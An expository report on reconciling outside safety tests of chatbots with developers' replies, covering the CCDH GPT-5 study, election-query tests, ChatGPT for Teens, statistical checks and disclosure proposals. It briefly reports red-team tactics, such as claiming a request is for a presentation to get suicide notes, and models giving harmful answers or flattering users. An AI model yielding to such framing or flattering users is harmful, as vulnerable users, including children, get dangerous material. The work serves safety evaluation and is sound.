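Refusals change between model generations, sometimes for the worse. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models and later their successors with the same 726 adversarial prompts. With text prompts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time and GPT-5 26.2%. For Claude, the rate rose from under 3% with Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% with Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's Pixtral models improved slightly but remained the worst.

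The size of these increases is uncertain. The paper's summary reports overall rises of 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, which do not match its detailed rates, and the panel of graders changed between rounds. Even so, the results do not support the assumption that a newer model must be safer.

### Judging the reply "that model is no longer in use"

A developer may correctly reply that the tested snapshot has been retired, but most of the finding can still hold. How much the reply weakens the finding depends on whether the tester was making a claim about the current product, a problem that several models share, or what the developer did at the time.

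The reply that the tested model has been retired is a fair objection to a claim about today's product. A headline that presents GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate as GPT-6 Astra's is misleading. Researchers and journals are also responsible for part of the delay between testing and publication. But retiring a model does not show that the developer fixed the problem. To show that, the developer needs to give results for both models on the same test, preferably while outsiders can still run the old one.

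An old finding is more likely to apply to the successor if its cause probably survived the change of model. Bean and colleagues found the same breakdown with three models from different companies, and traced much of it to what people left out of their messages. A new model does not change how people describe their symptoms, although it may ask better questions. Findings about abilities should also carry over better than findings about refusals, since developers rarely set out to make a successor less capable. (A successor can still be a smaller model that lacks some of the old one's abilities.)

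A finding about a retired snapshot is weak evidence about later models when the cause was specific to that snapshot and the developer has removed it. For example, the flattery that OpenAI introduced into GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew within days is little evidence of how GPT-5 behaves. Similarly, a finding about a classifier is out of date once the developer replaces the classifier, unless someone shows that the same attack works on the new one.

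In cases between these, an old result is a reason to test the successor. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, defend a review that combined studies of language models in mental health. They argue that health researchers routinely pool treatments that are not exactly the same, but they agree that versions under one name can perform differently. Pooling can reveal a pattern across models but not the rate for an untested model.

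A developer also cannot cite a clean audit of a retired model as evidence that its replacement is safe. In Ford and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5's low rate of harmful answers would have been a poor predictor of Sonnet 4.5's rate. A later release date is not a substitute for testing either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer groups of models scored higher on average, but that models from the same period differed too much for hospitals to rely on recency.

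Retiring a snapshot does not affect claims about the developer's past conduct. If a company described a model as safe at launch and testers then got dangerous answers from that snapshot, the launch claim was wrong or incomplete, whatever the company sells now. People used the model in the meantime, and some may have acted on its answers. The developer could have found the same problem by running the same test before release. The test result does not show whether the developer knew about the problem. That would take internal records or an admission, such as OpenAI's statement that none of its tests before the April 2025 update measured sycophancy.

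### Who can still run a retired model

Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights long term, which means for the lifetime of the company, according to Facchini's summary of the policy. On its deprecation page, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date. For now, a request for a retired Claude model returns an error.

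The promise could still help in a dispute. Outsiders lost access to Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic's API on June 15, 2026, but Anthropic could still run Apollo Research's deception scenarios on the released snapshot and publish the results. Readers would have to trust Anthropic's account unless the company let Apollo take part.

OpenAI's deprecation page contains no commitment to preserve weights. It says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown. That might suit a large customer whose product depends on an old model, but the page lists no price and no equivalent for researchers. Google describes retired models on its cloud as permanently deactivated, which means customers can't use them, but it's unclear from this description whether Google keeps the weights.

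Preserved weights would be enough to recheck a claim about the model itself, but to recheck a claim about the system, the developer would also have to restore the system prompt, classifiers and routing used at the time. Settings used in the original test can also become unavailable. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, so repeating an old experiment at a fixed temperature requires an earlier API version and a model that still allows the temperature to be set.

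Open-weight models avoid the access problem. Llama 3, one of the models in the health-advice trial, will remain available to anyone who keeps its weights, whatever Meta does. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir et al., 2025) suggests including an open model for comparison in studies that depend on a commercial one. Later researchers could then check the method by repeating the open-model part of the study, but they would learn nothing new about the closed model.

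## Working out why two findings disagree

A person who has to explain why an outside test and a developer's test disagree usually has incomplete records, a few versions that still run, and a limited budget. It helps to work in this order, because the early steps cost almost nothing and sometimes settle the dispute:

1. State both claims exactly.
2. List everything that differed between the two tests.
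3. Check whether chance could explain the gap.
4. Run the matched re-tests that are still possible.
5. Report which explanations remain open.

### Restating the claims

"The model is unsafe" is too vague to compare with another finding. An exact claim includes the system, the date, the measure and the counts, such as "on May 3, through the API, this snapshot gave harmful answers to 30 of 200 prompts by our definition of harm".

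The evidence needed also depends on the claim. One authentic transcript is enough to show that a system can produce a dangerous answer. Showing how often it does so requires a defined set of prompts, and showing that one model is worse than another requires a test that treats both alike. A developer's reply may address only one of these claims. Some replies contain no results. For example, "The app has more guardrails" describes a design, so it cannot refute a measured rate.

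### Prompts, grading and effort

Two tests that disagree may differ in snapshot, surface, host, date or safeguards. They may also differ in prompts, grading or the testers' effort, and any of these last three can produce a large gap in results even when the system is the same.

Developers often test with a broad mix of requests, many of them easy to refuse, while an outsider may choose prompts because they have worked before. Both sides therefore need to use the same prompts. If a developer does not want to release its prompts, it can run the outsider's.

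Findings can also disagree because the graders differ. Suppose a system gives harmful answers 2% of the time by the developer's standard, and the outsider's grader marks those answers as harmful along with a tenth of the answers the developer accepts. The outsider will report about 12%. Graders agree least where harm is a matter of judgment. When two assistants graded the same chatbot replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores had a correlation of 0.68 for referring the user to help but only 0.09 for harmful advice.

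Each side can check for this by grading the other's saved answers. Regrading requires no access to the model, so it still works after the developer has retired the snapshot.

Effort includes the number of attempts, the freedom to reword a prompt, and the length of the conversation. If every attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester who makes seven attempts per prompt and counts any success will report a rate of about 13%. In practice, some prompts produce a harmful answer nearly every time and others almost never, so repetition usually raises the rate by less than this. A re-test should keep the number of attempts and the rules for rewording fixed.

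### Whether chance is enough

For two rates from separate sets of answers, the usual check divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the rate for all answers combined. As in Kaplan's test, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. With 300 answers each, rates of 2% and 14% give a z of 5.4, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. With 25 answers each, the same rates would give a z of about 1.6, so the next step would be to collect more answers before looking for a cause.

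When both tests used the same prompts, a paired test is better. It excludes prompts on which the two verdicts agreed and measures whether the disagreements go in one direction more often than chance would explain.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot gave harmful answers to 2% of 300 prompts, but an outsider runs the same prompts with the same grader and gets 14%. The developer tested snapshot A in the app, and the outsider tested snapshot B through the API.

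Because both the snapshot and the surface differ, the two results alone cannot show which one matters. Two matched re-tests supply the missing combinations:

| | App | API | Effect of the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A | 2% (developer) | 12% (re-test) | 10 points |
| Snapshot B | 3% (re-test) | 14% (outsider) | 11 points |
| Effect of the update | 1 point | 2 points | |

Switching from the app to the API adds 10 points for snapshot A and 11 for snapshot B. Updating from A to B adds 1 point in the app and 2 through the API. Switching to the API therefore explains 10 to 11 points of the 12-point difference, and the update explains the remaining 1 to 2.

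The evidence is stronger for the surface effect than for the update effect. With 300 prompts in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the surface effect is about 6 to 14 points for snapshot A and 7 to 15 for snapshot B. For the update, the interval is −3 to 7 points through the API and −1.5 to 3.5 points in the app. Both update intervals include zero. The investigator can report that the surface accounts for most of the gap and that the test was too small to detect an effect of the update, but not that the update made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 14%, the investigator would need about 4,400 prompts per cell.

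The separate effects do not always sum to the whole gap. If both re-tests had given 3%, changing either the surface or the snapshot alone would have added 1 point, while changing both added 12. This could happen if the new snapshot refused less often but a filter in the app blocked the extra harmful answers. The gap could not then be sensibly divided between the update and the surface, because it would take both to produce it.

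Suppose the developer retired snapshot A before anyone ran the re-tests. The outsider can still run snapshot B in the app and get 3%, which shows that B behaves very differently there than through the API. But nobody outside the company can find out how A behaved through the API. If its rate was 12%, the API was already this bad when the developer published its 2% figure, and the developer had overlooked it. If its rate was 3%, the update made the API much worse while the app's filters hid the change. The remaining evidence fits both explanations, which call for different remedies.

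After A is retired, outside testers also can't check the developer's 2%. In this example, both sides used the same prompts and grader. If they had not, the 1-point difference between A and B in the app could have come from the prompts or the grading, and nobody could rerun A to find out.

Each additional difference between two setups doubles the number of combinations, so four differences produce 16. Few testers can run that many. Starting from one side's setup and changing one thing at a time until it matches the other's takes fewer tests, and the first changes should be those involving anything that will soon become unavailable. This shows which changes move the result when made in that order, though a different order could attribute different shares of the disagreement to each change.

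Even a complete set of re-tests can trace a disagreement only to the things the tester changed. Encarnación and colleagues left the system prompts, moderation and other features of ChatGPT and the API as they were, because they wanted to audit each as users get it. In a test like theirs, any difference between ChatGPT and the API includes the effects of all those features together. Usually only the developer can separate these effects, by switching the features off one by one.

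### GPT-5 and GPT-4o in 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH)'s test of GPT-5 shows how much of the procedure can be done with published facts. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52.

CCDH and the press used these counts to claim that GPT-5 often gives harmful answers to such prompts, and does so more often than GPT-4o. They also made a claim about the consumer product. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that CCDH found more harmful responses from GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT".

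The counts are strong evidence for the first claim if one accepts CCDH's definition of harm. Allowing for chance, the rate on prompts like these is probably between 44% and 61%.

These results are weaker evidence that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o. The unpaired formula gives a z of about 1.4, and two equally harmful models would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval puts GPT-5 between 3 points better and 22 points worse than GPT-4o.

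But both models got the same prompts, so the right test is a paired one. Its result depends on how many prompts drew a harmful answer from only GPT-5 and how many from only GPT-4o. The totals give only the difference between those two counts, which is 11. If the counts were 18 and 7, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they were 31 and 20, it would do so about 16% of the time. CCDH could get the actual counts from the answers it already has.

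In another of CCDH's comparisons, the difference is too large to need a significance test. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The effect on safety depends on the kind of encouragement. Offering to expand a diet plan keeps a risky conversation going, but asking whether the user is safe right now may help. Counting the two together would penalize a model for checking on someone in danger.

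### What OpenAI's objections cover

OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API and that ChatGPT had since improved. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* quotes the company's list of improvements, which included an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing to safer models, and parental controls.

The objection about the API is a fair criticism of anyone who presented 63 harmful answers out of 120 as the rate in the ChatGPT app. It does not affect the finding for developers who use the API. By itself, it also does not explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, unless using the API changed the two models' answers by different amounts.

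The October update limits what the study shows about ChatGPT after that date, but not what it shows about OpenAI's launch claims.

OpenAI did not give a rate for the app, and responses in an app are not always milder than those through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API than through the consumer interfaces.

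CCDH had some evidence of its own from the app. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations CCDH's researchers had with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on September 16, 2025, using the account of an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes and gave instructions for very low-calorie diets. The researchers sometimes added that the request was for a presentation, which helped get ChatGPT to comply.

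These conversations show that the app could give harmful answers to an account with a child's stated age, but not how often it did, because CCDH reported the 20 worst responses without comparing them with a fixed set of prompts. The conversations took place before the October update and did not include GPT-4o.

OpenAI could have answered both objections by running CCDH's 120 prompts in ChatGPT on GPT-4o, GPT-5 as it was before October 3, and the updated GPT-5, then having graders from both organizations mark all 360 answers. Comparing GPT-4o with the earlier GPT-5 would have shown whether the ranking held in the app, and comparing the two versions of GPT-5 would have shown what the update changed.

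On October 27, OpenAI published results from its own evaluations, including a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. The same reduction on CCDH's prompts would cut the 63 harmful answers to between 13 and 22. On OpenAI's difficult tests about suicide and self-harm, however, bad answers fell only by about half, from 12.6% to 6.7%, which would leave about 33 of the 63. These projections are rough because the prompts and graders differed, but the gap between them shows why OpenAI's general figure is a poor substitute for running CCDH's test.

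Grading is another difference, which neither objection covers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits instead of just refusing. CCDH found that the model often put warnings next to the risky material, but considered these warnings a token gesture. A grader who follows OpenAI's approach might accept some of the same answers. Part of the dispute could therefore be about what counts as harm, which agreement about snapshots and surfaces would not resolve.

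### How far the study of delusions helps

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to the missing re-test by running both models through the API and in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's negative behavior was much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5's differed little. If CCDH's prompts followed this pattern, running them in ChatGPT would have reduced GPT-4o's harmful answers more than GPT-5's and widened the gap that CCDH reported. Addressing OpenAI's objection about the API might therefore have made GPT-5 look worse by comparison.

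But there is little evidence that the pattern applies to CCDH's test. Kirgis and colleagues studied 20-turn conversations about delusions and conspiracies, whereas CCDH asked for material on suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Of the behaviors they scored, harmful advice is the closest to what CCDH measured. GPT-4o averaged 1.12 for harmful advice through the API and 0.44 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 averaged 0.06 and 0.14. With 14 conversations per condition, either difference could be due to chance, and the two human graders agreed less on harmful advice than on any other behavior.

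Kirgis and colleagues also ranked the two models in the opposite order from CCDH. In October they found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4o on both surfaces, although the API alias they used for GPT-5 had behaved far worse in August. Their study is therefore a good reason to ask CCDH for the exact identifier and test dates, but it cannot show what CCDH would have found in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, so outsiders can't compare the two models there. They can compare them through the API only until December 11, 2026, and this would be a true repeat of CCDH's test only if CCDH used GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot.

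Three questions remain open: whether GPT-5 was really worse than GPT-4o on these prompts, what the rate was in the app before October, and how much the update reduced it. CCDH could probably answer the first from its files. OpenAI could answer the other two if it has kept the old versions and their safeguards.

### Election questions in 2024

The objection to API tests predates GPT-5. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, faced it after a test in January 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions a voter might ask to five models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Most raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. None of the models correctly stated that Texas bars voters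 from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls.

Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024) documents the tested models well. It gives identifiers such as GPT-4-0613 and Llama-2-70b-chat-hf, and names the hosts, Deep Infra for Llama 2 and Mixtral and OpenRouter for Gemini. The testers acknowledged that the chatbots might answer differently from the APIs.

Proof News treated the differences in inaccuracy among Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral as too small to be meaningful, but it called those three the least reliable and GPT-4 the most accurate. Each of the three gave inaccurate answers more than 60% of the time, and Claude did so nearly half the time. With 26 questions per model, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the sample was too small to separate the three clearly from Claude.

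A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use a product called Meta AI. Unlike OpenAI in the CCDH dispute, Meta then ran the same prompts on the consumer product, and it said that most of the responses directed users to authoritative information from election officials.

Meta's re-test was the right kind of evidence, but Meta reported too little of it. It said "most" instead of giving a count, and the expert raters did not grade the new answers. An answer can also direct someone to an official website and still contain a false deadline, so the share of answers that do this does not measure accuracy. Meta AI may have differed from the tested version of Llama 2 in its weights, instructions and tools, so the re-test could not show which of these helped.

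Meta's reply also did not invalidate the finding about Llama 2, because chatbots from Perplexity Labs and Poe used the model and the public could get its answers without visiting Meta. Meta's guide made developers responsible for assessing risks in their products but did not mention elections.

Google told Quartz that the developer version of Gemini lacked the election restrictions in its consumer app. This is a plausible reason to expect the app to behave better, but it also confirms that Google had left developers without that protection. In mid-February, after the test, Anthropic had announced a pop-up that would direct American voters to a nonpartisan website, and it said the pop-up would not appear through the API. These differences are reasons a test of the chatbots might have gone better, but neither company showed that it would have.

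OpenAI responded with a general statement about its safety work, and Mistral did not respond. OpenAI had promised that month to send people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, and none of the GPT-4 answers in the test mentioned the site. Checking whether OpenAI had kept that promise would have required testing ChatGPT.

A follow-up by Proof News shows how an update during testing can confuse such comparisons. Claude's API answered that there were reasonable arguments on several sides of whether climate change is a hoax, while Anthropic's chatbot firmly rejected the idea. The reporter also asked the API whether a journalist should accept a bribe from an official, and at first it would not advise either way. Anthropic updated the API while the reporter was still working on the article, and the new version recommended against the bribe. If the reporter had compared the old API answer with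 a later chatbot answer, the two would have differed in date as well as in whether they came from the API or the chatbot.

### ChatGPT for Teens in 2026

Common Sense Media tested the consumer version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not object that it had used the API. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the nonprofit's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts sent from ChatGPT accounts, most of which were registered to teenagers. About half the prompts were sent before OpenAI launched its new teen experience on August 18, and half after.

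Three psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute ran the prompts before and after the launch on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. The table gives the share of responses to those 201 prompts that included each kind of help. The last column comes from the unpaired formula and treats each prompt as independent, which probably makes the changes look more certain than they are.

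| Kind of help | Before launch | After launch | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 2.2 |
| Specific health professional | 68% | 58% | 2.1 |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% | 0.7 |
| Trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 2.4 |

The fall in hotline referrals is probably real, but the fall in referrals to any resource could easily be due to chance. The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, depends only on the later figure, not on a decline.

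*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) says OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both results can be true because OpenAI described how often hotlines appeared among its users, while the institute measured how often they appeared when psychiatrists thought a response needed a crisis resource. More hotline messages do not necessarily mean better targeting, since ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that did not warrant one. To contradict the institute, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations that got a referral, with its definition of a crisis, or run the 201 prompts itself.

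The cause of the change in referrals is unclear. The institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the teen settings from that of any update to the underlying model between July and late September. Such an update is possible, since OpenAI updated the API alias that follows ChatGPT's fast model on August 6, during the institute's first round of testing, and released GPT-6 Astra in September. The two rounds also differed in account type, with only paid accounts in the first and both free and paid accounts in the second.

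The institute could have used adult accounts as a control group by running the same prompts on them in both periods. A similar change on those accounts would have pointed to the model, and a change only on teen accounts would have pointed to the new settings. Without this control, the results show what responses the test accounts got before and after the launch, but not what effect ChatGPT for Teens had.

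One of Common Sense Media's criticisms does not depend on whether the settings or the model was responsible. Robbie Torney, who runs the organization's AI programs, told Dupré that the new version does not act very differently from the old one in alerting parents, avoiding friend-like behavior and helping with learning. The cause makes little difference to a parent if OpenAI promised an improvement and the product did not improve.

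### Alerts that did not arrive

OpenAI's strongest objection concerns alerts to parents. The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but got no alerts. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours.

The institute checked and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The lack of alerts on the recently linked accounts is therefore weak evidence about how alerts normally work. The missing alerts still matter to parents, because OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after the institute's test.

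The accounts with older links are better evidence, but the institute does not say how many there were. If there were six, getting no alerts would still be compatible with a true alert rate as high as 39%. Testers also need to separate the eating-disorder conversations by date, because OpenAI did not launch alerts for that subject until September 10.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, because the only accounts that triggered them had weeks of sensitive conversations. But those accounts had also been linked to a parent for longer. A matched re-test could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day, and then holding the same conversations. If alerts arrived, a delay after linking would probably explain why none had arrived before. If they did not, the institute's explanation would be more convincing.

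The test of age prediction has a similar problem. Testers spent seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussed middle school, and said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen experience. OpenAI says prediction can take up to two weeks, so the system might still have moved them after the test ended. Even so, the test shows that a child who claims to be an adult can go a week without the full protections. OpenAI says such users get weaker protections in the meantime, but the institute saw no sign of them.

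The dispute about Study Hours, by contrast, is over whether a parental control should be optional for the child, which no re-test can resolve. Parents can set a period in which new chats start in a tutoring mode, and a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI agrees that this is possible and says it is intentional. The wording of OpenAI's announcements can still show what it led parents to expect.

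### Standard replies and the evidence they need

Developers give many of the same replies across disputes. The table shows what would support each reply and which part of the tester's finding would remain even if the reply were correct.

| Developer's reply | Evidence it needs | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The tester used the API, not the app | The same prompts in the app at about the same date, with counts | The finding for developers and for people who use their products |
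| We have since updated the model | Old and new versions on the tester's prompts, with the same grading | The finding about the old version, and any conflict with claims made at its launch |
| We have retired that model | Results for its successor on the same test | Claims about past conduct, and problems that several models share |
| The tester used another company's host | The same prompts through an official route | The finding for that host's customers |
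| Our other safeguards would have blocked the answer | The tester's actual prompts and outputs, run through the safeguards in use at the time | The finding about the model without those safeguards |
| We could not reproduce the result | The same version, settings, type of session and number of attempts | The tester's saved answers, if they are authentic |
| The feature was not active yet | Results separated by whether it was active, and the instructions users had at the time | The lack of protection during the delay |
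| The behavior is intentional | A description published before the test | The question of whether the design is good enough |
| Our own data show the opposite | Rates for the same kind of case, with definitions and totals | The finding on the tester's prompts |
| The prompts were unrealistic | Evidence of how often real users send similar requests | The finding that someone who tries can get the answer |
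| The sample was too small | A confidence interval that includes no difference, or a larger repeat | Each harmful answer as proof that the system could give it |

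## What testers should record and developers should disclose

Several recent disputes remained unresolved because someone had not recorded a detail that would have been very easy to save. Critics and defenders of GPT-5 could not compare the CCDH's results with later ones without the exact identifier and test dates. Facchini stored the 2025 responses without naming the model that produced them. Software can log most of these details automatically, but only while the test is running.

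### A minimum test record

The table lists what a tester should save for every run. The last column shows a completed record for an invented test of a model called example-3.

| What to record | Why it matters | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier requested | Shows whether the tester asked for a fixed snapshot or an alias | example-3-latest |
| Identifier returned | Can reveal the snapshot behind an alias, or a switch to a fallback model | example-3-2026-10-02 |
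| Time of each request | Lets others compare the answers with dated updates and server faults | November 9, 2026, 14:02 to 15:10 UTC |
| Surface | The app and the API can run different models and safeguards | API |
| Host | Hosts can add filters or compress the weights | The developer's own servers, no reseller |
| Account | The plan can determine the model, and past flags can tighten the safeguards | Pay-as-you-go, opened in June, no warnings |
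| Region | Features and legal restrictions differ between countries | Ireland |
| Settings | Reasoning time, randomness and length limits all affect answers | Medium reasoning, temperature 1, limit of 2,000 tokens |
| System prompt | The same weights behave differently under other instructions | None added |
| Tools | A search tool can supply or change an answer | All off |
| Raw outputs | Either side can grade them again after the model has gone | 600 responses, with refusal codes and logs |
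| Control set | Shows ordinary variation and any change during the test | 50 prompts, run first and last: 45 and 44 refusals |

The requested name is often not enough to identify the snapshot tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Saving the returned identifier gives others a specific provider claim they can try to check. A temperature of zero or a fixed random seed is no substitute, because these settings reduce variation within one snapshot but don't keep that snapshot in service.

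Test results can depend on the host even when the model's name is the same. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a refusal from GPT-5 on Azure may come from the filter.

The control set takes the most effort. Suppose refusals fell from 45 of 50 at the start to 31 of 50 at the end. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large, so the system probably changed during the test. The tester should then report the earlier and later results separately, or rerun the whole test.

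For a consumer app, some entries will be unavailable, and the tester should write "not shown" instead of guessing. Wang and colleagues handled this well by publishing their approximate matches between app and API names, along with the subscription plans and the collection dates for each model and benchmark. An app record should include a screenshot of the model menu and the memory and personalization settings. If the test concerns children, the record should also include the account's registered age and when the account was linked to a parent.

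### What existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts. To meet the minimum, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and which safeguards were active in each evaluation. If none was identical, full credit requires an estimate of how the tested versions' abilities differed from the released model's. Full credit also requires reporting sampling settings, limits on computing resources and the number of runs.

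By this standard, OpenAI's description of a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" in the GPT-6 Astra card is too vague because it does not identify the safeguards. But a developer could earn full credit without naming a snapshot that outsiders can call. The sample text identifies an invented model, "Apex 2.7-post", by its build time and describes it as the released version, but a customer would still have to work out its API identifier.

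*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader checklist for anyone who evaluates an AI system. It covers the exact version, the components included and excluded, added tools, and the auditor's level of access, including whether safeguards were on. Most test reports don't list the changes that would make the result obsolete, though testers could easily add them. A tester could write, for example, that a finding no longer applies once the alias points to a new snapshot.

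Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale of 0 to 2 for how fully they described each feature. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen scored zero on access, and none scored 2. These scores measure only reporting, so a low score does not mean that the evaluation was bad.

Neither checklist has an item for the returned identifier, the account or the region. McCaslin and colleagues wrote mainly for developers, who know which of their own servers they are testing. Outside testers don't know which server they are testing, so they need to keep a longer record.

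People who report a single dangerous answer usually fill in a form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 such reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Developers said that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, which matters because of local laws. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. A developer that says it could not reproduce a flaw may therefore never have asked for the information it needed.

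People may give up on longer forms. The forms ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues' own form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, shows only the questions relevant to the case, and can send one report to several companies. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

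### What developers could supply

Even a perfect test record contains only what the provider reveals. Five disclosures would fill most of the gaps.

| Disclosure | Question it would help answer | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifiers beside the results in system cards | Did both sides test the same weights? | Very little |
| A dated log of safeguard changes | Did a filter or system prompt change between the tests? | Attackers learn that a filter is new |
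| A version stamp on every response, in the app as well as the API | Which model and configuration produced this answer? | Attackers can look for older configurations |
| An API endpoint that reproduces the app | How often does the public get harmful answers? | Attackers can automate their attempts |
| Research access to old snapshots | Was the old finding right, and is the successor better? | Computing, staff time and old vulnerabilities |

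Facchini recommends that every API response identify the model version that generated it. This would reveal what Facchini calls product drift, where the same name comes to refer to a different model, but not version drift, where the provider delivers the same model differently, for example with new safety filters. Each response therefore also needs a code identifying the configuration of prompts, filters and routing. The code could hide the details of the configuration and still let outsiders see that two answers came from different configurations.

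Only the companies can provide an endpoint that matches the app. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the apps' behavior by adding leaked system prompts to API requests. With a matching endpoint, a tester could finish in hours the work that took Wang's team days of controlled browsing.

Some companies already publish part of this information. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves each model, including a 4-bit format for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision. Of seven companies with both a chatbot and an API, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

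### Security, cost and speed

Security is the best objection to opening old snapshots and app-like endpoints to everyone. An old model may have weaknesses that its successor lacks, and attackers could practice on an endpoint with the app's exact safeguards. A company could limit both to vetted researchers and cap the number of requests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show sensitive details of a test to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement. The security objection is much weaker against naming a snapshot.

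Cost is a serious objection to keeping old models available, because a model occupies expensive chips even when few people use it. Loading an old snapshot on fixed days to answer queued requests would cost less than running it continuously. Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to resist formal disclosure thresholds, which would raise companies' compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, but do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

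The need for fast fixes is a good reason not to require notice before every change, but a company can still log each change afterwards, because a date and a one-line description take minutes to write.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Requiring developers to report "material" changes leaves them to decide what is material. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

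| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals shift past a threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Behavioral drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component change | The developer changes a system prompt, classifier, document source, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

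OpenAI's rewrite of GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality would set off the component trigger. Its October 2025 update to GPT-5 would probably set off the capability trigger, which covers large changes in refusals as well as ability. The drift trigger is useful for problems like the server faults that affected Claude in 2025, which a log of intended changes would have missed but regular checks of the model's answers might have caught.

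Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and the capability and drift triggers depend heavily on the choice of prompts. A developer that knows the prompts could keep its model's answers to them steady while other answers change. Rotating the prompts and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones would make this harder. The component trigger avoids this problem because it requires no measurement, but it would also cover trivial edits and small experiments, so the log could become very long. Someone comparing two tests could still search the log by date.

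The proposal fits hosted models best, because a developer may never know how other people have changed its published weights.

### Terms that may discourage testing

Disclosure is less useful if testers risk losing their accounts by checking it. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of nine providers may discourage outside evaluation. Cohere's terms are the clearest case, since they ban using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

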